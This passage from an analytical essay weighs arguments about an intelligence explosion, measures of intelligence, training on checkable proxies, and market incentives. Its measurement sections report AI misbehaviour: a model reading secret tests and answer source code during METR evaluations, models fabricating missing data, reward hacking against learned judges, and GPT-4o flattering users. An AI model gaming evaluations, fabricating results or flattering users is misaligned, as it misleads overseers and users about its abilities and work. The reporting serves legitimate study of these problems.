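The weights favour simple environments for the same reason that scientists prefer simple explanations, and they can change which agent scores higher. Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with a weight of 1/2 and a complex one with a weight of 1/8. An agent that collects 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one scores 0.475, while an agent that collects 0.6 and 1 scores 0.425. With equal weights, the second agent would score higher.

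Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because finding K(μ) would require checking every shorter program to see whether it also produces the environment. Some of those programs never stop running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. Legg and Hutter conceded that turning their definition into a practical test would be difficult. Their formula still answers the objection in its strict form, because it gives "more intelligent" an exact meaning without assuming that intelligence is a single ability.

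#### The choice of scale

On Legg and Hutter's scale, intelligence cannot increase without limit. An agent's score is a weighted sum of its expected rewards across environments. The weights add up to at most 1 and the total reward in any environment is at most 1, so no agent can score above 1. This limit is a feature of the scale and doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. An agent that goes from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999 gains less than 0.1 in total, although each step cuts the gap between its score and 1 by 90%.

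Chalmers acknowledges that his argument has the same problem. For any measure of intelligence on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. If an ability doubles with every generation of AI, for example, it grows exponentially, but its logarithm rises in equal steps. Kelly came across a case of this when he asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that AI improves one level at a time, and that each new level takes exponentially more computing power and complexity. Kelly took this as nearly the opposite of an explosion. But steady improvement could still transform the world if AI at one level could cure a disease that AI at the previous level couldn't.

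In 2017, Kelly could find no measure of AI performance that doubled at regular intervals. METR has since provided one, the time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by others put the doubling time closer to four months.

Ord thinks time horizons are probably the wrong tool for detecting an intelligence explosion, because they can become infinite while other measures of intelligence stay finite. Suppose an AI system has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work. If that chance is 4%, the system will finish a 17-hour task half the time. The task length for the same success rate rises to 34 hours at 2% and 69 hours at 1%. At zero it is infinite, even though going from 1% to zero only removes mistakes that were already rare.

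Ord finds that the choice of measure often determines whether growth counts as faster than exponential, but matters much less to whether it is heading for infinity. A critic can make exponential progress linear by plotting its logarithm, but the logarithm of a quantity that reaches infinity in four years also reaches infinity in four years. To hide a true singularity, the critic would need a scale with a built-in ceiling, like Legg and Hutter's.

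#### Speed and intelligence

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter expresses doubts about what an explosion would mean and separates an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If simulated people and the simulated world around them both ran a thousand times faster, the people would notice no change and be no cleverer. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises a similar point by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, that a dog thinking much faster would still never beat a decent human at chess.

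Walsh's example is right about dogs, but people can already do research. A laboratory whose researchers thought a thousand times faster would make discoveries sooner even if none of them became more intelligent, though experiments would still limit their pace. Faster thinking might therefore produce a singularity without any increase in intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure would not reflect this gain in speed, because an agent that takes a century over each move gets the same score as one that makes the same move in a second.

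### No free lunch

François Chollet, the engineer who created the neural network software Keras, argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky replied almost passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

One of Chollet's arguments rests on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for optimisation in 1997. The theorem shows that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Chollet concluded that general intelligence doesn't exist, because a method can only be good at some problems by being bad at others.

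A small example shows why the theorem is true. Suppose a method has to predict a third coin flip from the first two. There are eight possible sequences of heads (H) and tails (T). The rule "repeat the last flip" is right for HHH, THH, HTT and TTT. The opposite rule is right for the other four. Any other rule is also right for four of the eight.

This calculation treats all eight sequences as equally likely. In a world like that, a thousand heads in a row would tell nobody anything about the next flip, and no animal or machine could learn from experience. Our world has patterns. Yudkowsky gives the example of Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of heads, after M heads and N tails, as

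(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 98 heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives a 99% chance of heads on the next flip. It learns just as easily if the coin favours tails, and with a fair coin it soon settles near 50% and loses very little accuracy. But it can't detect that a coin is alternating between heads and tails, which a person notices at once. Yudkowsky therefore ranks a person as a more general learner than Laplace's rule. He ranks Solomonoff induction above both. It is an ideal method that could learn any pattern a short program can produce, but no ordinary computer can carry it out.

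The theorem allows for a machine that is better than people at everything people do. If it ruled that out, it would also rule out people being better than chimpanzees at nearly everything that matters to either. Yudkowsky's example is that people, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon, although evolution prepared neither for it.

A more modest argument for specialisation holds up. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, point out that a system with finite energy can do better at a few tasks if it doesn't spread that energy over many. They cite AlphaFold, which greatly improved predictions of protein shapes because its designers built it for that purpose. This is a good reason to expect specialists to beat generalists of the same size. But it doesn't set an upper limit for either, and a generalist with a thousand times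 the resources may still beat the specialist.

### Bodies, cultures and geniuses

Chollet also argues that intelligence depends on its surroundings. He compares improving only an AI's "brain" to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more. A human brain in an octopus's body might not even learn to move its eight arms. Children who grow up without human company never fully acquire language, so culture provides much of what we call human intelligence. Most people with extremely high IQs don't have extraordinary power, as they would if brains were what mattered. Chollet concludes that civilisation as a whole creates AI, and that no single machine will be able to create a better one, just as no single person can.

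Yudkowsky accepts that learning takes some experience but objects that Chollet never shows that it takes much. An AI system might need three days to master an octopus's body, and it isn't clear why that would slow anything down. People could also learn to control a robotic octopus from a console, as they learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes.

His reply about geniuses is stronger. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's. All human brains are close copies of one design, so we can learn little from the differences between people about what a very different design could do. Humans build rockets even though the cleverest chimpanzee doesn't, so the abilities of one primate species don't set a limit for all primates.

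Yudkowsky's main counterexample to the argument from culture is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. People built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and no one person could have reinvented it all. AlphaGo Zero played against itself for three days, without records of human games, and became far better than any human player.

This refutes the claim that no single system can outdo a whole culture, but Go is an unusually favourable case. The program could play millions of games inside a computer, and the rules determined who won each one. Researchers can't work that way, because they have to find out from the world whether an idea is right, and sometimes they can't tell even then. Yudkowsky sees no sharp boundary between learning Go and learning to do research, and he is right that no theorem proves there is one. But no theorem rules one out either, and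 success at Go doesn't show how far self-play can go in research.

Chollet's claim that scientific progress is roughly linear is a stronger objection to a fast singularity. Yudkowsky broadly accepts the claim for recent decades and blames human bureaucracies, which a single AI system wouldn't have. Another explanation is that discoveries get harder to make, as Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips. Which explanation is right doesn't depend on how intelligence is defined, but it greatly affects how much AI could speed up science, because AI systems doing research would avoid the bureaucracy but still face the harder discoveries.

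### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the idea of general intelligence was "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports.

LeCun argued that people think their intelligence is general only because they can't imagine the problems they are unable to think about. His example was chess, which people play badly because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Ordinary computers now beat every grandmaster.

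Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that a brain is roughly a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, so it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He found it remarkable that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

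The two men were partly answering different questions. Hassabis described what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, while LeCun described what people can do with the resources they have. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied in a paper two months later that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

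Even if LeCun is right, his view gives no reason to think that AI will stay near the human level, and if anything it suggests the opposite. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) starts from the same premise, that people can learn only some learnable tasks, and concludes that a truly general AI could do things no person ever will. LeCun expects machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", according to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*. Most people would call such a machine superintelligent. His doubt that language models will lead to one soon is about the technology.

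Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of AGI. They define it as AI that can learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly an AI learns new skills, because nobody could finish testing every skill one at a time.

Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal doesn't avoid the problem of combining many abilities. One system may learn languages faster while another learns to use tools faster, so somebody has to decide how much each skill counts. They also leave open how to judge which tasks are useful. Their definition, which the best-known critic of general intelligence helped write, covers AI research because that is a task people can do. A machine that met it could learn to design AI systems better than its designers, which is what Good's argument for an intelligence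 explosion needs.

### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers expected some readers to deny that intelligence is one thing, so he restated his argument in terms of particular abilities. This version has two premises.

1. There is some ability, G, that amplifies itself. We can build systems that have more of it than we do, and any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with still more G.
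2. There is another ability, H, that people care about, and a large enough increase in G always brings an increase in H.

Then, unless something prevents it, both abilities explode. G might be skill at programming, and H might be skill at scientific reasoning. If each generation of AI has 10% more G than the last, G grows a hundredfold within 49 generations. If a hundredfold rise in H needs a thousandfold rise in G, H takes 73 generations to grow that much. A weak connection between the two abilities delays the explosion in H but doesn't prevent it.

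Chalmers weakens the second premise so that a system with a lot of G doesn't need any H itself, provided it can build systems that have it. People have done something similar with chess by writing programs that play far better than they do. This answers Szabo, because specialised programs might win every market, as he expects, while the system that designs them keeps getting better at designing.

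The premises also need to be true of only one type of AI system, not every possible mind, as long as each system builds successors of the same type. So Kelly's examples of parrots and octopuses don't affect the argument.

This version avoids the objection that intelligence isn't one thing, but it still depends on the proportionality thesis, which was already the weakest part of Chalmers's argument. The thesis is now about G instead of intelligence, and is just as hard to prove. Chalmers also admits that increasing G may not improve the abilities people want. Programming ability could explode while the ability to make peace or be happy stayed the same. He suspects that enough abilities would rise together to make the explosion interesting, but he offers no data.

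Much of the dispute about intelligence is therefore over what the word means. Even if Kelly and LeCun persuaded everyone to stop using it, AI systems would improve just as fast. The two factual questions left are how much further improvement each gain in AI research ability brings, which Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate, and whether different abilities rise together.

### Do AI abilities rise together?

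Psychologists have found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Many explain this by a general factor, called g, that contributes to all the scores. Others consider g a statistical artefact. Even if g is real, Chalmers warns that abilities that are correlated in people need not be correlated in machines.

Researchers have applied the same statistics to language models. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation in scores between 1,232 models on a public leaderboard, so a model's overall ability predicted most of its results. But in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors across 29 models and 27 tasks, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

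Burnell's study covers fewer models but more kinds of task than Ilić's leaderboard, which used only a handful of tests and included many models that were modified copies of one another. The difference between one factor and three may therefore come mostly from what each study measured. Both studies are also old by AI standards.

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on a similar idea. It gives each model one number for its capability and each benchmark one for its difficulty, and uses the gap between them to predict how well the model will do on the benchmark. Epoch could calculate such an index even if the abilities had little to do with one another, just as decathlon officials can add up points for throwing and running. The index is evidence of a common ability only to the extent that its predictions are accurate. It also covers only the abilities that benchmarks test.

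The pattern does not hold outside language models. AlphaGo Zero was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. LeCun points out that computers could do calculus decades ago but robots still can't do what any cat can. Language models also have uneven abilities. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were much better at engineering than at making research decisions.

So abilities seem to rise together within one type of system, at least on the kinds of test that researchers give to language models. That is enough for Chalmers's second premise, which only has to hold for one type. But the correlation may have a cause that would be absent in an intelligence explosion. Developers who spend more on a new model usually give it more computing power and more data of every kind, which raises all its scores at once. If that explains the correlation, improving one ability might not improve the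 others.

The key test would be to train a model intensively on programming alone and see whether its other abilities improved. If they did, a laboratory could concentrate on the skills that speed up AI research and gain the rest with little extra work. If they didn't, AI might become vastly superhuman at software and mathematics while remaining ordinary at running a hospital. People would probably still call that a singularity if the software kept improving, but they would notice it less in their daily lives.

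Uneven abilities could also slow the loop. AI research, like intelligence, involves several abilities, because researchers have to choose a problem, write the code, run the experiment and judge the result. If AI systems improve a thousandfold at coding but not at judgement, Amdahl's law implies that judging will limit the speed of their research, as it would for a team of people. Chalmers's G would then grow only as fast as its slowest part. In the summer of 2026, that part still seemed to be judgement about research.

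## Can research improve an ability that nobody can measure?

Developers can train a more capable AI system without settling what intelligence is, but they need some way to tell a better answer from a worse one. For many abilities, there is no easy or reliable way to do this. If research can improve only the abilities that developers can score, AI might improve quickly at programming while staying mediocre at the judgement that AI research also requires.

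### How training raises a score

Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. A simple version works like this:

1. The model attempts the same problem several times, say eight.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward. For a programming problem, it runs the code against a set of tests and awards 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average. If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so a pass is 0.75 above it and a failure 0.25 below.
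4. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the choices made in above-average attempts become more likely and the others less likely.
5. It repeats this with many other problems.

This works without a definition of programming ability, but the checker has to be right and the model has to succeed occasionally. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

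The method suits verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly. If training requires a million graded answers, a person who spends ten minutes on each would need about 83 years of full-time work. A thousand computers could grade them all in about 17 minutes if testing each answer takes one second.

Chen and colleagues rank the available checkers by how far a developer can trust them:

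- **Formal verifiers**, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, never accept a false result if they work as designed.
- **Tests that run the code** are reliable but incomplete, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong.
- **Learned judges** are AI models that grade other models' work. They make mistakes, which the model in training can learn to exploit.
- **The model's own confidence** is the cheapest signal and the easiest to fool.

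The order matches how far self-improvement has gone with each kind of checker, though they call this an observed pattern, not a measured law. In an experiment they describe, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. Without an outside check, the revisions soon became little more than rewording. A single check in the third round got the models making progress again.

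### Why originality is harder to train

There is no set of tests for a research idea, so a developer who wants to train an AI for originality has to rely on a judge. Even a good judge's approvals are unreliable when good ideas are rare. Suppose an AI judge approves 90% of good ideas and only 1% of bad ones. If half of all ideas are good, about 99% of the approved ideas are good. If only one idea in a thousand is good, that share falls to about 8%, and training would mostly reward bad ideas that the judge wrongly approved. A proof checker doesn't have this problem, because it approves no invalid proofs, however rare valid ones are.

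Current AI judges also err in the harmful direction. Chen and colleagues cite SoundnessBench, a test built from 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had already scored for soundness. All twelve leading models tested were too optimistic. Even with better judges, somebody would have to think of the question and notice if it was no longer worth answering, even though it still scored well.

A laboratory with good judgement about which ideas to back eventually builds better models, so developers can train a model's judgement on such results, but only slowly. If it takes six months to learn whether a research direction was right, each project supplies two rewards a year. Developers can get more rewards by asking a model to predict the results of experiments that people have already run. This is useful, but it trains the model to choose among existing ideas, not to come up with new ones.

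### When the score and the goal come apart

A proxy is a score that stands in for something harder to measure. Schools use exam results as a proxy for learning, and pupils under enough pressure to raise their results find ways to do so without learning more. The same thing happens in AI training. At first, the easiest way for a model to get a higher score is usually to give better answers. Once it has made the easy improvements, exploiting the mistakes of the judge that scores its answers may be easier than improving further. Chen and colleagues cite work by Gao and others on learned judges in which the true quality of answers rose with training, peaked and then fell, while the score kept rising.

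Pressure to finish a task can have a similar effect. In another test that Chen and colleagues describe, the only correct response was to admit that the task could not be done. Seven leading models failed to behave honestly in 34% of cases. When the data they needed were missing, all seven made some up, and they differed only in whether they said so.

Even a perfect checker doesn't guarantee steady progress. One researcher trained models on programming problems with a reliable pass-or-fail reward, and their success rate climbed and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. The training process itself caused the collapse, since the models had no faulty checker to exploit.

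AI systems can sometimes detect that a proxy has failed. A-Evolve-Training spent several weeks improving a medium-sized language model with no person involved. Midway through, its internal score was reaching record highs while its results on an outside test stayed flat. It began to treat a very high internal score as a reason to reject a version of the model, and it finished eighth of roughly 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard. This is encouraging for automating research, but the system could detect the problem only because it had a second, independent score, which may not exist for research questions that lack any good score.

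### Three measurements that went wrong

Even programming and puzzle games, which seem easy to score, have caused serious trouble in 2026.

#### A model that cheated

METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of software task that it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same way. On one task, its trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. On another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated such attempts.

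| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

These estimates run from a day and a half of work to nearly seven weeks. If time horizons double every four months, the difference equals about a year and a half of progress. Leaving the cheating out may not be the fairest choice, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

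METR considered none of the three numbers robust, which left it less certain about Sol's abilities. It still concluded, from other test results and the long-term trend, that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research.

Training models not to cheat could make measurement harder, because it may reward models for not getting caught. METR says it would worry more if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train on the model's written reasoning, which makes the model less likely to learn to hide its intentions there.

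#### Tests that failed correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that companies used for years to compare their models. Progress seemed to be slowing, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its older models often failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the audited problems were seriously flawed.

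Most of the flawed problems had tests that were too narrow. One test required a function with a particular name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct solution failed unless the model guessed it. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are flawed. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best models scored 80.9%, so they were much closer to the useful maximum than they appeared to be, and some of the apparent slowdown came from flaws in the test.

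The scores were too high for another reason. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, which it must have seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone. Those are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than scores had improved in the previous six months.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It later audited that test too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

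#### Software that forgot

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. An AI model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored at most 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. With a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories, it scored up to 99.9%, and the run cost less.

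OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% without any change to the model.

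The standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The other harness shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, mixed the two. It compared Astra's 99.9% on the second harness with Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, so a fair comparison puts its score at about eight times Sol's, rather than thirteen.

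#### What bad measurements cost

A developer can often work with a faulty test, because the better of two versions of a model still scores higher if the faults affect both equally. Faults are more dangerous when they favour one version for the wrong reason. For example, if a test rewards cheating, a laboratory that keeps whichever version scores higher will select for cheating.

OpenAI warns that flawed tests can also affect research priorities. Somebody who trusted Sol's original score might have spent months improving its ability to learn games, when the quickest way to raise the score was to stop deleting its memory. Errors like these keep slowing research, but they don't look like a fixed limit on it. OpenAI found both the flawed programming tests and the memory problem by looking closely at failures.

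### The loop may need only what can be checked

For the feedback loop to accelerate, AI only has to improve at the work that produces better AI, and much of that work can be checked. For example, researchers can test whether a program trains a model with less computing power. Chen and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs and tests them automatically, has already produced faster code for the main calculations in AI models and better schedules for Google's data centres.

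In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whether algorithmic progress accelerates depends on narrow capabilities, the ones that help to find better algorithms, but not on broad ones. Better algorithms also improve broad capabilities, but the pass-through, the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, can change.

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency grows by 5% a month and the pass-through is 0.4, so broad capabilities grow by 2% a month. A year later, efficiency is growing by 10% a month, but the pass-through has fallen to 0.1, so broad capabilities grow by only 1%. The laboratory's customers see their AI assistants improving half as fast as before, even though its research is moving twice as fast.

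The general condition for broad capabilities to accelerate is

total elasticity + percentage change in pass-through per 1% gain in efficiency > 1

where the total elasticity is the strength of the loop that improves algorithms. If it is 1.2, each 1% gain in efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 0.2%. If the same gain lowers the pass-through by 0.5%, the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by 0.3%. The sum is 0.7, so algorithms accelerate while broad capabilities slow down.

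A shortage of data might reduce the pass-through. Better training methods could make AI superhuman at optimising code, where running the code provides feedback, but not at managing a hospital, where useful examples are scarce and results take months. The ability that improved more slowly would then limit economic output. In a survey of over 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. That is consistent with AI progress speeding up in only some areas, but slow adoption would produce the same answers.

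A weakness of this reply to the measurement problem is that some AI research is also hard to check. Developers can quickly test whether a change makes an existing model run faster, but they may have to train a large model to find out whether a new model design is better. If AI can improve only the parts that are easy to check, the acceleration may be one of the temporary growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect.

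But a narrow acceleration could become a broad one. While trying to raise a benchmark score, an AI system might discover how to learn from very few examples and keep learning on the job. That would ease the shortage of data that held back its other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think this is possible, but they consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. They expect rapid progress in software, mathematics, games and perhaps computer-aided materials design, and slow progress in messier fields.

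### Abilities that nobody specified

Useful abilities can also appear without anyone measuring or even defining them. Evolution favoured animals that left more surviving offspring, with no test of mathematical ability, and the brains that resulted could eventually do calculus. Similarly, developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a text. Without anyone having to define translation, models trained this way learned to translate and to answer questions, because both help with prediction.

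More recently, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were and which moves to make in what order. It adapted the notation to games it had never seen, and needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the levels.

These examples refute the claim that research can produce only abilities that researchers have first defined. They are less useful to a developer who wants a particular ability, such as good scientific judgement, by a particular date. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years, and the proxies it produced were imperfect. It gave people a taste for sugar and a desire for sex, but people invented artificial sweeteners and contraception, which let them satisfy those desires without getting calories or having children. Similarly, training on checkable tasks may produce good judgement as a by-product, or it may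 produce something that only resembles good judgement on the tests.

### Who decides what counts as AGI?

Definitions also help people recognise when something important has happened. There is no agreed test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but several organisations have proposed tests.

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and many colleagues defined AGI as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, reasoning and memory, and made each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. The scores make progress visible, but the equal weights they chose may not reflect how much each ability matters. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a worker who couldn't remember yesterday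 might be much less than 90% as useful as one who could.

ARC Prize instead defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By ARC Prize's measure of efficiency, Astra has passed the typical person at the games in the test. ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, while the real world often has neither. It had already said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

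The term AGI has also had legal consequences. *The Information* reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, had privately agreed to define AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but it depends on the market as much as on the system's abilities. Under terms the companies announced in October 2025, OpenAI could declare that it had reached AGI, but a panel of independent experts had to confirm it. Confirmation would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, if that access had not already expired. Naming who decides lets a contract use the term even if nobody agrees on what it means.

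### Has the singularity begun?

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that the take-off had started. In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, announced on X that we had entered the singularity. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a forecast that is easier to check. According to Cunningham and colleagues, he gave a 60% chance in May 2026 that an AI system able to "autonomously build its own successor" would exist by the end of 2028.

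People who disagree about whether the singularity has begun may agree on all the facts but define the word differently. If it means the start of the process in which AI helps to improve AI, the singularity has already begun. If it means acceleration that would continue without more people or chips, the available estimates suggest that the singularity probably hadn't begun by mid-2026. Genewein and colleagues point out that the word has become a common name for any rapid take-off, including kinds of growth that never reach a mathematical singularity.

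In the usual sense, a singularity also has to happen too fast for people to follow or steer. METR failed to measure Sol because the model cheated and the set of tasks contained too few long ones. People can write longer tasks and make cheating harder, so the failure doesn't mean that AI progress has become too fast to follow. People can also still stop a training run, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

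Arguments over these labels hardly affect research directly. A better training method saves the same amount of computing power whether or not anybody calls the result AGI. But labels can affect research indirectly when money or rules depend on them. For example, OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself, and METR judged that Sol had not reached it. Such thresholds are meant to trigger stronger safeguards, so deciding that a model had crossed one could slow research.

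Disagreement is therefore more likely to delay the response to fast progress than to slow the progress itself. If every test result has three interpretations, a government can wait for a clearer result while laboratories continue their work. Outsiders also depend on the companies for much of the evidence. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings on Sol, although METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

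## Do consumer markets steer AI research away from general intelligence?

A company can measure whether people pay for an AI system without settling what intelligence is. If developers improve whatever they can measure, and they need sales to stay in business, AI might become excellent at whatever sells this year without getting closer to general intelligence. Companies could then spend heavily on AI without bringing a singularity any nearer.

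Long before chatbots, critics of capitalism had reasons to worry that markets would steer research in the wrong direction. Companies can sell attention more easily than research, and inventors collect only a small part of the value of their inventions. Employers don't need machines when workers are cheap, and large organisations may prefer control to ambition.

### Selling attention

Jeff Hammerbacher, who built Facebook's early data team, complained in 2011 that the best minds of his generation were working out how to make people click on ads. Advertisers pay for users' time, so a company funded by ads gains from anything that keeps people looking at the screen. A better video-ranking method can pay for itself within weeks, while a new machine learning method may take years to develop and still fail.

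AI companies have moved somewhat in this direction since 2025. That September, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, and a few days later OpenAI released a similar app built on its video model Sora. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT with American users on its free and cheapest paid plans. OpenAI promised that the ads would not influence the chatbot's answers, but they still give the company a reason to want longer conversations.

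Customers' approval influenced a model most clearly in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The chatbot began to flatter users and praise bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in trials with a small number of users. Customers' approval was therefore another proxy that diverged from the intended goal, because customers were unreliable judges.

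Flattery could slow AI research too, because a research assistant that praises a bad idea leads researchers to waste computing power testing it. But some customers reward flattery less than others. A programmer who pays for working code soon notices when the code fails, even if the conversation was pleasant.

Advertising has also paid for a good deal of deep research. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, when advertising brought in most of the company's revenue. They tested it on translation, which Google offers as a free service to attract users. A company that depends on attention can fund research that has little to do with attention, even if the need for attention distorts a particular product.

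### What inventors get to keep

A company may neglect research even when its customers would want the results. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would bring society $1 billion in benefits. If the company can charge for only 8% of those benefits, it would earn $80 million and lose $20 million, so it doesn't start the project.

Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated how much of the benefit innovators kept in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. In his model, an invention makes a product cheaper to produce, and the inventor sets a price between the old cost and the new one:

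price = new cost + α × (old cost − new cost)

Here α is the share of the saving that the inventor keeps at first. Nordhaus estimated it at about 7% by checking how much profit margins widened when productivity grew faster. If an invention cuts the cost of a product from $10 to $8, the inventor charges $8.14 and keeps 14 cents, while the buyer saves $1.86.

Rivals then copy the invention or find something better. Nordhaus assumed that this reduces the inventor's share by about 20% a year, leaving 2.6% after five years and less than 1% after ten. He added up the benefits over all years, giving later money less weight, and concluded that inventors capture about 2.2% of the total. His other estimates ranged from 1.3% to 3.3%.

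Nordhaus's two cents in the dollar include only profit above the normal return on an investment, so a company that recovered its research costs with an ordinary profit would count as capturing nothing. Inventors therefore have more than those two cents to pay for their laboratories. Nordhaus did not estimate how much worthwhile research companies fail to do. His figure is also an average, and he notes that drug companies seem to keep a substantial share of the value of new products. Even so, when almost all the benefit goes to other people, companies will probably do too little of the research that rivals can easily copy.

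AI research is fairly easy to copy. Nordhaus expected information to be hard to profit from because it is expensive to produce and cheap to reproduce. Denain and Wu (2026) likewise argue in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that if most of the cost of a new model goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can get the same result for much less. They cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models.

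Copying weakens the leader's motive to explore, but it also lets other laboratories catch up without repeating the work. If the leader hides its discoveries, it keeps more of the income, but its rivals have to repeat the work. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so Nordhaus's estimate is a reason to think that markets underfund AI research but doesn't show by how much.

### Cheap workers

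In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx argued that an employer will buy a machine only if it costs less than the wages it replaces. His example was a stone-breaking machine invented by Americans. English employers did not use it because English stone-breakers earned so little that the machine would have raised costs.

The same holds for AI. If a system costs $20,000 a year to run, an employer saves $40,000 a year by using it to replace a worker who earns $60,000. Where the same work pays $8,000, the employer has no reason to buy the system, however capable it is.

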